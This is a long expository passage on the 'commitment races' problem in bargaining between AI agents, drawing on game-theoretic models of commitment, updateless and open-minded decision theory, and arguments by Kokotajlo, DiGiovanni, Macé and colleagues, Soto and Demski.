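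If Alice has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and Bob to the Nash standard, she claims 66.7 points and he claims 100. Together, these claims require about 117 acres. Each sees the other as a bully demanding more than a fair share, and both end up with nothing, although 50 points would have been better than nothing for Alice, as would 66.7 for Bob. A milder punishment, such as refusing an excessive demand only some of the time, would reduce the loss without settling whose standard is right.

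If their standards had been reversed, Alice and Bob would not have fought. Alice would have claimed 50 and Bob 66.7, which together take only about 83 acres. So a commitment to one of these standards can be harmless or disastrous depending on who else has committed to what, which an agent can't check if it commits before meeting anyone.

Agents that agree on everything except who should get more can collide as well. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gave an example in April 2026. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same. The 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* treats this as one of two ways bargaining can end. Either the parties agree on compatible demands,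 or they lock in incompatible ones and each falls back on its outside option, which might be leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

Each AI could apparently avoid the problem by demanding 60 percent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that the AIs might reject this policy because an opponent who knows the demand will be withdrawn has a strong incentive to make such a commitment.

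Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that Bob has already committed to demanding 60 and that he will read her policy and choose his best reply. If she demands 60 unconditionally, she gets nothing from a committed Bob and 60 from a Bob who replies, which averages 30. If she promises to withdraw her demand and take what is left, she gets 40 from a committed Bob. But a Bob who reads her promise claims 99 and leaves her 1, so her average is 20.5. The promise is worth making only if she thinks Bob is more than about 60 percent likely to have already committed. If Bob could not learn of the promise, it would not reduce her payoff, and she should always include it.

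An agent may also have to act without being sure that the other side has seen its demand. *Unobserved Offers Bargaining* finds that wasteful conflict then occurs with positive probability, even if both parties know each other's preferences and can divide the surplus however they like.

### What the economic models find

Economists' models give conflicting answers about when attempts to commit end in disagreement. Much depends on what happens to a party that wants to back down.

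Vincent Crawford's 1982 model was the first to formalize Schelling's argument in game theory. Each party learns how much it would lose by backing down only after making its demand, and it never learns how much the other would lose. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, simplified the model. Alice and Bob claim shares of 100 points. With probability q, a party then finds that it would lose more than all 100 points by backing down, so it has to stick to its claim. Otherwise it can back down without penalty. If the claims are incompatible and only one party backs down, that party gets what the other's claim leaves. If both back down, they meet halfway.

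Suppose q is 0.2 and Bob claims 50. The table shows why Alice would not be content with 50 herself.

| Who has to stick to their claim | Chance | Alice gets if she claims 50 | Alice gets if she claims 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 50 | 55 |
| Only Alice | 16% | 50 | 60 |
| Only Bob | 16% | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 4% | 50 | 0 |
| Average | | 50 | 52.8 |

Bob can reason in the same way. In an earlier version of the paper, Dutta constructed an equilibrium in which each party claims the fraction (1 + q)/2, which here is 60 points. If Bob claims 60, Alice expects 48 points from claiming 60 as well, 43 from claiming 50, and 40 from claiming only the 40 he has left her. So she claims 60, and 4 percent of the time they both get nothing. Both would be better off if each claimed 50, but neither would keep to an agreement to do so.

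Dutta proved that whenever q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. For larger q, an equilibrium with disagreement still exists, though agreement is usually possible as well. If q is 0.9, for example, each party may claim 95, and they then lose everything 81 percent of the time. The problem remains even if the costs of backing down become public before the parties decide whether to do so, as long as backing down is either free or impossible.

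Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, considered irrevocable commitments that cost a little to make. The cost makes an even split unstable. If Alice expects Bob to commit to 50, she can get the other 50 without paying to commit. But if Bob expects her not to commit, he should claim everything. Ellingsen and Miettinen found two equilibria in which one party takes everything and only one symmetric equilibrium, in which both behave alike and disagree with high probability. Suppose committing costs one point and two uncommitted parties would split the 100 points evenly. In the symmetric equilibrium, each party then commits to claiming everything 98 percent of the time. They disagree in 96 percent of encounters, and each has an expected payoff of one point.

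In their 2008 paper, a commitment succeeds only with some fixed probability, and a party whose commitment fails must back down. Under these assumptions, both parties demand everything. According to Dutta, this result depends on every demand having the same chance of success, so that asking for more adds no risk. He also questioned why a party would have to give way regardless of what the other does. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes how aggressive, incompatible commitment attempts may be unavoidable when parties can try to commit only before negotiations and can't be certain of succeeding.

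Agreement returns once backing down has a known cost that grows with the size of the concession. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, found a single equilibrium under such conditions, in which a party's share rises with its own marginal cost of backing down. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, showed how this discourages greed. Suppose each party incurs a penalty of one point for every point it concedes, and Alice claims 80 of 100 points. Bob could settle for 20, but he does better to claim 50. The claims then exceed the total by 30, so whoever concedes incurs a penalty of 30. Alice's claim is so high that Bob would end up with 20 − 30 = −10 by conceding, which is worse than getting nothing, so he sticks to his claim. Alice would get 50 − 30 = 20 by conceding, so she gives way.

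In equilibrium, the parties make claims that add up to exactly the amount available. If each point conceded carries a penalty of a for Alice and b for Bob, the ratio of Bob's share to Alice's must lie between b/(1 + a) and (1 + b)/a.

| Alice's cost per point | Bob's cost per point | Alice's possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33.3 to 66.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 47.6 to 52.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 64.5 to 67.7 |

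The range of possible outcomes narrows as conceding becomes more painful, and the party that would find it more painful to concede gets more points. The power to commit affects how the parties divide the points, but they still divide all of them.

The same pressure can work when the parties don't know the costs in advance. Dutta also considered costs that range from zero to more than the whole sum, and assumed that each party learns both costs, with a small error, before deciding whether to concede. A larger claim then leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding, so the opponent is more likely to stick to its own claim. The parties never disagree if they face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be at least as high as they would be if every value were equally likely. One of his examples is Anna Hazare's anti-corruption campaign in India. Neither side knew at first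 how the public would react, but the size of the rallies made it obvious how much credibility Hazare would lose by retreating, and the government backed down.

Weak commitments cause little harm even when they clash. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, a buyer and a seller each announce a price, and each has a small chance of being unable to abandon it. In equilibrium, the seller asks for slightly more than the buyer offers, and they almost always settle in between. As the chance of being stuck shrinks to zero, the price approaches the Nash solution. Tatur compares this with German wage talks in 2015, in which the union IG Metall asked for a 5.5 percent raise, employers offered 2.2 percent, and they settled on 3.4 percent.

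Another safeguard is the chance to try again. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models two parties who make new demands in the next period if both refuse to concede, though delay leaves both worse off. They always reach an efficient split within a bounded time. In some equilibria, they start with extreme demands and soften them over time. If the parties would never go through with a delay that both prefer to avoid, they agree at once.

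An experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen offers some evidence about people. Pairs of participants divided 12 euros through an ultimatum game, in which one proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. When both could first make irrevocable commitments without seeing each other's, they tended to commit to an even split, and almost no money was wasted in late rounds. When neither could commit, rejected offers still wasted money even in late rounds. But these participants had practised against other people, and an even split was an obvious agreement. The two AIs in Kokotajlo's example have had no such practice, and each has its own idea of the obvious agreement.

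The models that predict disagreement best fit an agent that rewrites its decision procedure before meeting its opponent, because its commitment is absolute, the other side may not see it in time, and there may be no second round. Even these models may understate the risk of disagreement, because they only cover equilibria, in which each party has correct beliefs about the other's strategy. The two drivers who were each 95 percent sure that the other would swerve did not have correct beliefs about each other.

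### Foresight, reputation and power

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents who see the danger may choose poor commitments. They would weigh the benefits of further thought against those of committing early, but the race pushes them to commit sooner than they otherwise would. An agent may therefore make its most important commitments while it still understands little about bargaining. Waiting does not avoid the danger either, because an agent known to wait invites high demands.

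Another objection is that an agent gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would accept many other bad arguments for acting immediately, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hoped this was true but wouldn't count on it. The objection also assumes that the argument is bad, but it was a good argument for Alice when she faced the perfect predictor.

DiGiovanni adds that an agent can become powerful without being good at bargaining, because skill at solving problems alone or working towards a shared goal may not carry over. How well a bargaining method works also depends on the other side, so agents with different histories may learn different methods that each worked well where they were learned. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict. Fair demands are safer than aggressive ones because more kinds of agents accept them.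 But DiGiovanni disagrees with people who treat avoiding such conflict as assured.

Threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people today, partly because anyone who gives in to a bully can expect more bullying. Kokotajlo doubts that reputation would protect advanced AIs as well as it protects people. Few humans could commit themselves to endless retaliation, but an AI could do so by changing its code, and others would find its commitment easier to believe. A terrible enough threat could outweigh any concern about future bullies. An AI might also doubt that other powerful agents are around to notice if it gives in. And even people fight ruinous wars, especially where no higher authority governs them.

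Reputation can also make matters worse. When a party might be the stubborn type that never yields, others have a reason to imitate that type. In a 2000 model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, which Dutta discusses, this imitation can delay agreement. Kokotajlo notes that even when parties meet repeatedly, the first to commit may gain great control over the rest. In repeated games, the threat of future punishment can sustain very unequal arrangements as well as fair ones.

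Early commitments can collide even when one side is much stronger and the other knows it would probably lose a fight. Suppose a fight over 100 points would destroy 40 of them, and Alice would win the rest three times out of four. Fighting is then worth 45 points on average to Alice and 15 to Bob, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives her between 45 and 85. Alice's strength moves this range in her favour, but the range is still as wide as the 40 points a fight would destroy, so a more destructive fight would leave more to argue over. If Alice commits to 80 and Bob to 50, they fight, although either demand alone would have left the other side better off than fighting.

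DiGiovanni considers a split based on each side's odds of winning, which would give Alice 75. But she might exaggerate her chances, and Bob may be unable to check. Even if he could, he might hold out for a larger share. A stronger party may also have less to fear from retaliation, which Kokotajlo counts as a reason to expect more threats.

One reader of DiGiovanni's post suggested leaving these problems to future AIs, which should be better at solving them and will know more about their situation. DiGiovanni agreed that some of the work can wait, but warned that people might first make bad decisions about commitments and build them into early systems. A more capable successor would then have to follow through on those commitments even though it understood they were a mistake.

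## Committing on a mistaken or incomplete picture

Alice got +1 against the perfect predictor by committing early to always dare, whereas waiting would have got her −1. She was relying on the predictor to adjust to her. If she is wrong about that, committing early can ruin her, even when her only opponent has never taken part in a commitment race.

### An opponent who never adapts

Macé and colleagues add a second type of predictor to the game. They call it crazy, because it dares whatever Alice's policy is. Alice can't tell which type she faces, and she gives the crazy one probability c. If she always dares, the normal predictor swerves and she gets +1, but against the crazy one she crashes and gets −10. Her policy is therefore worth

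(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−10) = 1 − 11c.

If she swerves whenever she sees the predictor dare, both types dare and she gets −1, whatever c is. She also gets −1 if she waits to see the move before fixing a policy. Committing early to daring therefore gains her 2 − 11c over waiting, which is positive only when c is below 2/11, or about 18 percent.

| Chance that the predictor is crazy | Value of always daring | Value of waiting | Gain from committing early |
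|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| 5% | +0.45 | −1 | +1.45 |
| 10% | −0.1 | −1 | +0.9 |
| 18.2% | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 30% | −2.3 | −1 | −1.3 |
| 50% | −4.5 | −1 | −3.5 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Macé and colleagues give Alice 0 for winning instead of +1, which lowers the threshold to 10 percent. If a crash gave her −100 and the other payoffs stayed as they are here, the threshold would be about 2 percent.

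In their footnotes, Macé and colleagues use "crazy" to include predictors that dare by mistake or because they wrongly expected Alice to swerve. An opponent might also have evolved to prefer crashing or, more realistically, may have bound itself to some standard of fairness. One reader pointed out that a normal opponent who committed first would look the same. So c is the chance that the opponent dares regardless of Alice's policy, for any reason. This is why 2/11 matches the earlier finding that Alice needs Bob to notice her commitment at least 9 times in 11.

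If Alice's policy is to always dare and she sees the predictor dare, she can work out that it is crazy, since a normal one would have swerved. She still dares, because a normal predictor would exploit any exception she made for this case. She could safely make an exception only if crazy predictors had some mark that normal ones couldn't copy. If crazy predictors all drove red cars, for instance, she could swerve for red cars and dare against the rest. That policy would be worth 1 − 2c, which is better than always daring or always yielding unless she is certain which type she faces.

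Early updatelessness does not require Alice to dare. If her prior puts c at 30 percent, her best policy is to yield, and she gets −1, just as she would by waiting. She does worse than by waiting only if her prior for the crazy type is too low. Suppose she thinks c is 5 percent when it is really 30. She dares, expecting an average of 0.45, but averages −2.3. If she instead thinks c is 30 percent when it is really 5, she yields and gets −1. She misses the 0.45 she would have averaged by daring, but does no worse than by waiting.

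### Wrong probabilities and missing possibilities

If Alice suspects that her probability may be wrong, she can guard against the error in advance. Suppose she thinks c is equally likely to be 5 or 30 percent, and she can check which in a public accident register. Her average estimate is 17.5 percent, so always daring is worth −0.925, barely better than the −1 from yielding. But she can adopt the policy of daring if the register shows 5 percent and yielding if it shows 30, which is worth ½ × 0.45 + ½ × (−1) = −0.275. A normal predictor can't exploit this policy, because it can't change the register. An updateless agent can hold such a policy from the start and never revise its prior.

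An agent can't write a clause into its commitment about something it has never thought of. Macé and colleagues compare this to a player who discovers a crucial rule halfway through a board game. Before the discovery, the player had no opinion about the rule, not even that it was unlikely. Likewise, an agent that has never thought of the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard of fairness has no plan for an opponent who will fight over it.

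The usual rule for learning from evidence doesn't help Alice when she conceives of a new type of opponent. If she is certain that her opponent is of type X or type Y, evidence can shift probability between the two but can't lower their total. When she first thinks of a type Z, the rule would keep her certain of "X or Y" and give Z no probability. Pettigrew writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory one for newly conceived possibilities. Under a popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, Alice keeps the ratios between her old probabilities, so if she thought X twice as likely as Y, she still should after thinking of Z. The proposal doesn't determine how much probability Z should get, and its critics argue that thinking of Z can sometimes be a reason to change the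 ratios too.

Alice might instead assign some probability from the start to the hypothesis that everything she has thought of is wrong. In the comments on Macé and colleagues' post, a co-author agreed that she should do this and that it could prevent some bad commitments. But she would have to guess how well each policy does against an opponent she can't describe. And when the specific idea of a crazy predictor occurs to her, she still has to decide whether to reconsider her plan.

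Another way to avoid omissions is to start with a very broad prior that gives some weight to almost everything. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory), argues that this creates a different problem. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50 percent chance to its living on Earth and a 50 percent chance to its living in a world run by lizards, who richly reward agents whose policy is to reason updatefully everywhere else. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse to pay in the coin bet, even after it becomes obvious that there are no lizards around. An updateful agent would soon stop caring about them. A reader objected that some imaginary worlds would reward the opposite behaviour, so their influence might cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the point but doubted that everything would cancel.

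### Revising the prior without updating

Macé and colleagues ask what an agent that has already become updateless should do when a new possibility occurs to it. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. This keeps it consistent with its earlier self, but it can't correct for anything it overlooked then. Sometimes it can't even follow the plan, for instance if it discovers a rule in a board game that forbids the move it had intended to make.

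An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at time 0, when it went updateless, if it had then been aware of everything it is aware of now. It adopts that prior and switches to the policy that is best under it, among those consistent with what the agent has already done.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She expects any predictor to swerve if she always dares, so she adopts that policy. Then she sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her that it might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she still dares. If she is open-minded, she works out what probability she should have given to crazy predictors before the game. With no other guide, she might treat the two types as equally likely, in which case daring is worth −4.5 and she swerves. Macé and colleagues call the equal split an unrealistic example. They think it slightly more realistic for her to consider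 how opponents come to be the way they are, and how often that process produces one who never swerves.

An open-minded agent doesn't always back down when it sees the other side dare. If Alice decides that she should have given crazy predictors a prior probability of only 5 percent, daring is still the better policy by her revised prior, so she drives straight at the oncoming car. An updateful agent in her place would swerve because it knows that the predictor is daring. Alice gets the idea of a crazy predictor from what she saw, but she doesn't treat it as evidence that this predictor is crazy.

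In the comments, Kokotajlo called this reconstruction of a prior "fishy". It assumes that an agent can remove what it has observed and keep what it has come to understand, and he doubted that the two are so distinct. Even if they are, he thought, agents could still race each other to work out the consequences of what they know. The example somewhat supports his doubt about the distinction, because seeing the predictor dare gave Alice the idea of a crazy predictor and evidence for one at the same time. The sight might equally have made her wonder whether she had seen correctly, a possibility that Macé and colleagues mention in a footnote.

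Demski would let agents revise their prior as well as their list of possibilities. He imagines designers who want an AI to reason from human beliefs but can't decide which of two priors describes those beliefs, though the AI will be able to find out. If it stays updateless about this, it may keep making compromises with the wrong prior, which could be catastrophic by the standards of the right one. The designers would want it to learn which prior is right and drop the other. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. A critic replied that someone might punish this kind of learning too, and that no general test separates safe updates from unsafe ones. Demski was content to assume that nobody punishes such learning, provided the resulting theory also behaves fairly sensibly when somebody does.

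Kokotajlo has a personal reason to be wary of closed-mindedness. He recalls in *The Commitment Races problem* that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. A few years later, he was glad he had been unable to commit to anything. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks the reader to imagine how badly that would have gone if she could have made any threat credible. A closed-minded commitment, unlike an open-minded one, would have kept either of them from correcting what they had overlooked about bargaining.

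### An opponent who makes Alice think of something

A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. Suppose it knows that she has never thought of crazy predictors, but that seeing it dare would make her think of them and give them a probability of 50 percent. It foresees that she would then swerve, so it dares. Alice gets −1, whereas the predictor would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

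| Alice | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if half of predictors are crazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | +1 | −10 | −4.5 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some opponent does best by making it aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that opponent than it would have done with its old policy. They want an agent to be safe from such opponents and to follow the policy that is ex ante optimal by its revised prior, but the game shows that it can't always do both. If Alice's revised c is above 2/11, the optimal policy is to swerve once she has seen the predictor dare, and a normal predictor will exploit that. The only policy it can't exploit is to dare regardless, but by her revised prior, that is worth less than −1. If her revised c is below 2/11, daring is both optimal and safe.

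An agent could be open-minded except where that would make it exploitable, and keep its old plan in those cases. Macé and colleagues define this version but reject it because they think it overvalues avoiding exploitation. In Chicken, Alice would crash into every crazy predictor she meets, just as she would if she were closed-minded. She would gain 2 points against each normal predictor and lose 9 against each crazy one, so she would do worse overall if the two were equally common.

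One reader questioned whether Alice should be able to revise her plan. In ordinary Chicken, a driver's commitment is weaker if she can withdraw it. The reader thought that Alice should estimate how many of her opponents are crazy, decide whether to commit, and ignore later discoveries. A co-author replied that she can't estimate how common something is if she has never conceived of it. The reader is right that Alice loses something against normal opponents, but she would have lost as much if she had known about crazy predictors all along. With c at 50 percent, she would have planned to yield from the start, and a normal predictor would have dared.

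Jesse Clifton, one of the three authors, made this point in reply to Kokotajlo, who was not reassured. Kokotajlo compared Alice to someone who gives in to threats and then wishes they had never been born. Such a person is exploitable, even though they would have chosen to give in if they had known from the start that the threat was coming. He also expected the commitment race to return in another form. If agents revise their priors when they see strange behaviour, others will commit to strange behaviour to get it into those priors.

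Clifton answered that he meant an Alice who knew only that crazy opponents were possible, not one who knew from the start that her opponent would dare. Swerving is the better policy for her if such opponents are common enough, and he asked whether Kokotajlo thought she should never swerve, however common they were. He added that opponents gain less from an agent that responds to new ideas than from one that responds to all evidence, and that they have reason to make the agent that responds to new ideas aware only of things it would have wanted to know about beforehand.

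How far this protects Alice depends on how she sets her revised prior. If she assigns 5 percent to crazy predictors, a normal predictor that tries to impress her gets a crash, so it won't try. But if she divides her probability equally among all the types she has thought of, her opponents can shift her prior almost at will by bringing up new types. With one normal type and one crazy type, the crazy type gets half. If an opponent also brings up one that enjoys crashing and one that is bound by an odd rule of fairness, the three together get three quarters. Kokotajlo accepted that a revised prior may be harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, but he wanted to see how much of the problem that solves.

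Clifton's answer also overlooks that an opponent may choose to withhold information. Suppose that c is really 5 percent, but Alice puts it at 30 percent when she first thinks of crazy predictors. She would correct this to 5 percent if she also realized that drivers who never swerve seldom live long. If she has thought of neither idea, she dares, which is worth 0.45 on average. She would also dare if she had thought of both. If she has thought of only the first, she yields and gets −1. A normal predictor therefore has good reason to tell her the first idea and keep quiet about the second. She would have wanted to know both beforehand, but knowing only the first is worse for her than knowing neither.

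### Whether Alice can now safely commit early

Open-mindedness makes it less dangerous to commit early. An open-minded agent can go updateless now and correct plain oversights as it discovers them, while a closed-minded agent is stuck with whatever it missed before committing. Clifton's main concern was agents that commit on "dumb" priors because they think it dangerous to think any further. An open-minded agent has less reason to fear new ideas, because it judges its policies by the prior of a more aware version of itself. If Alice's prior lacks only the idea of a crazy predictor, and half of all predictors are crazy, open-mindedness improves her average result from −4.5 to −1.

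But she would also have got −1 by waiting, so in that case the repair avoids the crash by giving up what she hoped to gain by being early. If crazy predictors are rare and she knows how to weigh the possibility of meeting one, she keeps the gain but still crashes when she does meet one.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that agents face a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the bargaining power they get from not letting what they learn affect their actions. He thinks open-mindedness doesn't remove this trade-off. Open-mindedness helps identify partial commitments that look good given our current understanding of game theory, but that understanding is itself a prior that may be mistaken. In the comments on his post, Soto adds that an agent has to decide in advance which information it will act on, and it can decide wrongly.

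Clifton replied by distinguishing two cases. In the first, the agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded could hurt it, such as that others might punish it for doing so. If that reason is strong enough, open-minded updatelessness itself recommends that the agent stop being open-minded. In the second, the agent knows of no such reason, so it would be arbitrary to believe that open-mindedness does more harm than good, and the agent may as well continue.

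Clifton meant this as a defence of open-mindedness as a standard for judging policies, and it is a good one, though he accepted part of Soto's point. The defence gives less guidance on when an agent should commit. The case without a specific reason covers agents that have never considered how an opponent might exploit a new idea. An agent that has worked through the Chicken example already has a specific reason to worry, so in bargaining it will usually be in the other case. It then has to decide whether and when to close its mind, using only the possibilities it has thought of so far.

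Macé and colleagues list circumstances in which an open-minded agent might want to close its mind. Staying open-minded may take more computation, or it may lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Other agents may also find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. Suppose that if Alice adopts a policy of always daring, Bob has a 95 percent chance of recognising it when her mind is closed, but only a 75 percent chance when it is open. He yields if he recognises the policy and dares if he doesn't. With a closed mind, daring is worth 0.45 to her. With an open mind it is worth −1.75, so she does better to yield and take −1. By her present beliefs, closing her mind therefore gains her 1.45 points, but she gives up the chance to correct those beliefs.

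## Why being updateless leaves the timing problem in place

Alice might hope to avoid deciding when to commit. She could wait until somebody makes a demand, and then do whatever it would have been best to commit to beforehand. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* calls this a "generalized precommitment". People who want protection from blackmail, but can't foresee every form it might take, commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. They leave the details for later because the commitment seems good by definition.

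If being updateless works, nobody has to hurry to commit. Alice could study game theory for ten years before she meets Bob. When he makes his demand, she would ask what a wiser version of her earlier self would have committed to. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone can say what this earlier self is supposed to know. DiGiovanni and Soto each give a reason to think the timing problem would remain even if Alice could say.

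### When neither agent adjusts to the other

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni first grants that an agent can really decide updatelessly when the critical moment comes, and that it can make its opponents believe this. Both are large assumptions. The agent would have to override its habit of acting on its current beliefs, which works in the vast majority of situations, and work out in retrospect which policy had been best ex ante. Its opponents, knowing how natural the habit is, might doubt that the agent had given it up.

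DiGiovanni also accepts that updatelessness can prevent some foolish commitments. If Alice's demand clashes with Bob's only because she never thought of his standard of fairness, open-minded updatelessness lets her correct the oversight. The argument concerns what happens after both have corrected such oversights:

1. An agent loses bargaining power if its demand depends on the other side's demand.
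2. An updateless agent therefore keeps its demand from depending on the other's, even if it learns the other's demand before acting.
3. If both agents do this, they are in effect playing Chicken simultaneously.
4. In simultaneous Chicken, an agent does best to dare if its prior makes it confident enough that the other will swerve, and nothing guarantees that the two agents have the same prior.

If Alice and Bob both have the policy of always daring, it makes no difference who sees whose car first, so they might as well have moved simultaneously. But updatelessness alone does not make an agent ignore the other's demand. Letting her move depend on Bob's weakens Alice's bargaining position only if Bob adjusts to her. If her prior assigns a probability above 2/11 to Bob daring whatever she does, her best policy is to yield when she sees him dare. Whether two updateless drivers crash therefore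 depends on what each believed about the other when they froze their priors.

| Alice's estimate that Bob will dare regardless | Bob's estimate that Alice will dare regardless | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Both always dare, and each gets −10 |
| 5% | 30% | Alice dares and gets +1; Bob yields and gets −1 |
| 30% | 5% | Bob dares and gets +1; Alice yields and gets −1 |
| 30% | 30% | Each will yield if the other dares, so they avoid a crash if either sees the other's move in time |

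The drivers crash only if both are confident. In that case, each had given a 5 percent chance to something that was true, and discovering it on the road doesn't change their policies. Updatelessness therefore does not prevent the crash, but the argument doesn't show that two updateless agents will usually crash.

A shared prior would help a good deal. If Alice and Bob know they share one, each can work out what the other expects, so they can't both dare while confident that the other will swerve. But they still need some way to tell which of them should yield. Without one, they will still crash now and then, like the two blindfolded drivers.

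### What an action should depend on

Soto reaches a similar conclusion with a more general argument. Suppose Alice may learn some fact before she acts. If her action depends on the fact, she can respond well to it, but other agents who foresee her response may be able to exploit it. She therefore has to decide whether and how her action should depend on the fact. Soto holds that no rule for making this decision is correct for every prior, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

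Alice can't always safely react to a fact just because nobody else can influence it. Reacting freely works for the weather and for the accident register she consulted about crazy predictors, but it fails in the coin bet. Nobody can influence how the fair coin lands, yet Alice loses by letting the news of heads change what she does, because the person tossing it can reward her for a policy of paying. To apply such a rule, she would also have to judge which facts other people can't influence, and she would make that judgement from her prior too.

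The trade-off would disappear if Alice could foresee every situation in which a fact might matter. Soto illustrates this with the bet on the trillionth digit of pi. If Alice knew that the digit's only other use was to answer a question on a television quiz, she could resolve to compute it for the quiz and forget it immediately afterwards. If she instead knew which bets people would offer her, she could resolve to pay in those bets and use the digit everywhere else. But she usually can't list the situations ahead of her, and she may not even know what kinds of facts she will come across.

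Chicken shows that no policy suits every prior. Alice does better by always daring if Bob adjusts to her, but by yielding if he dares regardless, so her choice has to depend on how likely she thinks each kind of Bob is. A reader commenting on Demski's 2019 post *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* made the general point that when a game has several stable outcomes and players aim for different ones, no player is best against all opponents, because the best strategy depends on whom one faces. Alice could study Bob to find out which kind he is, but that might make her commit too late.

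Being partly updateless doesn't solve the timing problem, because an agent can be partly updateless in countless ways. One agent might let its policy ranking change with what it learns about an opponent's preferences but not with what it learns about their demands, while another might do the reverse. Soto notes that the possibilities don't form a single scale from less to more updateless, so two agents that both aim for a sensible middle course may end up partly updateless in quite different ways.

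### Learning everything before deciding what to use

Alice can't avoid the timing problem by learning everything she can and only then deciding which of it to use, even though nobody forces her to act on what she knows. Soto explains that this fails because Alice's decision either depends on what she has learned or it doesn't.

Suppose Alice decides whether to ignore Bob's claim only after seeing it, and Bob claims 99 points in the demand game. If she ignores his claim and asks for 50, both get nothing. If she takes it into account and asks for 1, she gets one point, so she takes it into account. If Bob foresees this, he will claim 99. Her extra deliberation doesn't change what he does, because she still takes whatever he leaves.

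Now suppose that before seeing Bob's claim, Alice resolved to ignore it. She claims 50 whatever he does. This works if he adjusts, but leaves her with nothing if he has claimed 99 regardless. Her resolution is just early updatelessness, and she based it on what she believed about Bob when she made it.

She might try something in between, such as ignoring claims above 60 and adjusting her own claim to fit the rest. Bob can then claim 60. Alice also has to choose the cut-off. If she wants to learn more first, she has to decide which of that information may affect it. She can repeat this as often as she likes, but eventually she has to choose something using the beliefs she has at that moment.

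Let x be everything Alice learns, including Bob's claim, and let F(x) be the part she decides to use. Her action, g(F(x)), is still a function of x. Unless she would take the same action whatever Bob claimed, his claim affects what she does, and he can choose it with that in mind.

However, not every such function favours Bob. Many second movers in Copenhagen answered a claim of 80 by asking for more than the remaining 20, so first movers did better by claiming 65. The second movers' response depended on the claim but didn't reward higher claims. But Alice has to settle on such a response before she is tempted to give in, and if Bob won't adjust, carrying it out leaves her with nothing.

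### Competing to decide first

Soto quotes Demski's post *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* to describe what happens when two updateless agents meet. Demski once hoped that updateless decision theory would help explain how agents coordinate, and in the post he gives his reasons for no longer expecting it to.

Demski pictures an updateless agent as always trying to win a "most meta" competition. It doesn't want to look at any information until it has worked out the best way to use it. It wants to announce binding commitments before other agents do, so that they have to react to its commitments, but it also wants to understand in detail how they will react. When two such agents meet, they enter what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision", in which each tries to work out how the other's behaviour depends on its own, and has to do so updatelessly.

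Soto's quotation leaves out a correction by Demski, who first writes that the agent wants to move first in every game, then adds that it really wants to be able to move first if it chooses. On this view, deciding early can only help, as long as the agent can decide to wait. So an updateless agent could begin with the policy of thinking for longer. But it would use its early beliefs to choose whether to wait, and those beliefs would have to be good enough for it to recognize how poor they are. Demski notes that logical induction, the best theory of uncertainty about calculations he knew of in 2019, guarantees almost nothing about beliefs at such an early stage.

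The competition also makes the decision harder and leaves less time for it. In the demand game with whole-number claims, Alice has 101 possible actions but 101¹⁰¹ possible policies, because a policy specifies a response to each of Bob's 101 possible claims. She has to choose a policy early and by simple enough means that Bob can predict the result. Demski concludes that two people trying to settle policies early are in the same position as two people trying to settle actions late, but with more options and less time.

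He compares their method to writing decisions on slips of paper without peeking. Other agents may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can use past experience to guess what the others will do. If an agent freezes its prior before it has such experience, the experience can't change how it ranks its policies.

Freezing priors earlier also weakens the reason to expect Alice's and Bob's to match. Some moral theories ask people to choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance, as if they didn't know who they were. An updateless agent coordinates with itself in much the same way, since the Alice who sees heads and the Alice who sees tails both consult the same prior. But Alice and Bob have separate priors, so they don't share a veil. As Demski points out, people's beliefs are roughly similar because everyone has spent a long time learning about the same world. Alice and Bob lose that source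 of similarity when they set aside what they have learned.

Demski suspects that agents can settle on one of several stable outcomes only by learning about each other, in real or imagined encounters. This seems to be true even of FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if it can prove that the other player will. Although FairBot relies on logic, one can lay out its calculation as a series of rounds in which it cooperates at first and continues as long as the other player has never defected. Learning is also dangerous, because repeated games have a great many stable outcomes and some of them are very bad. Demski offers all this as intuition, not proof. He also says that the competition to be most meta is only one way to picture updatelessness, and that there may be a more useful one.

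### Functional decision theory

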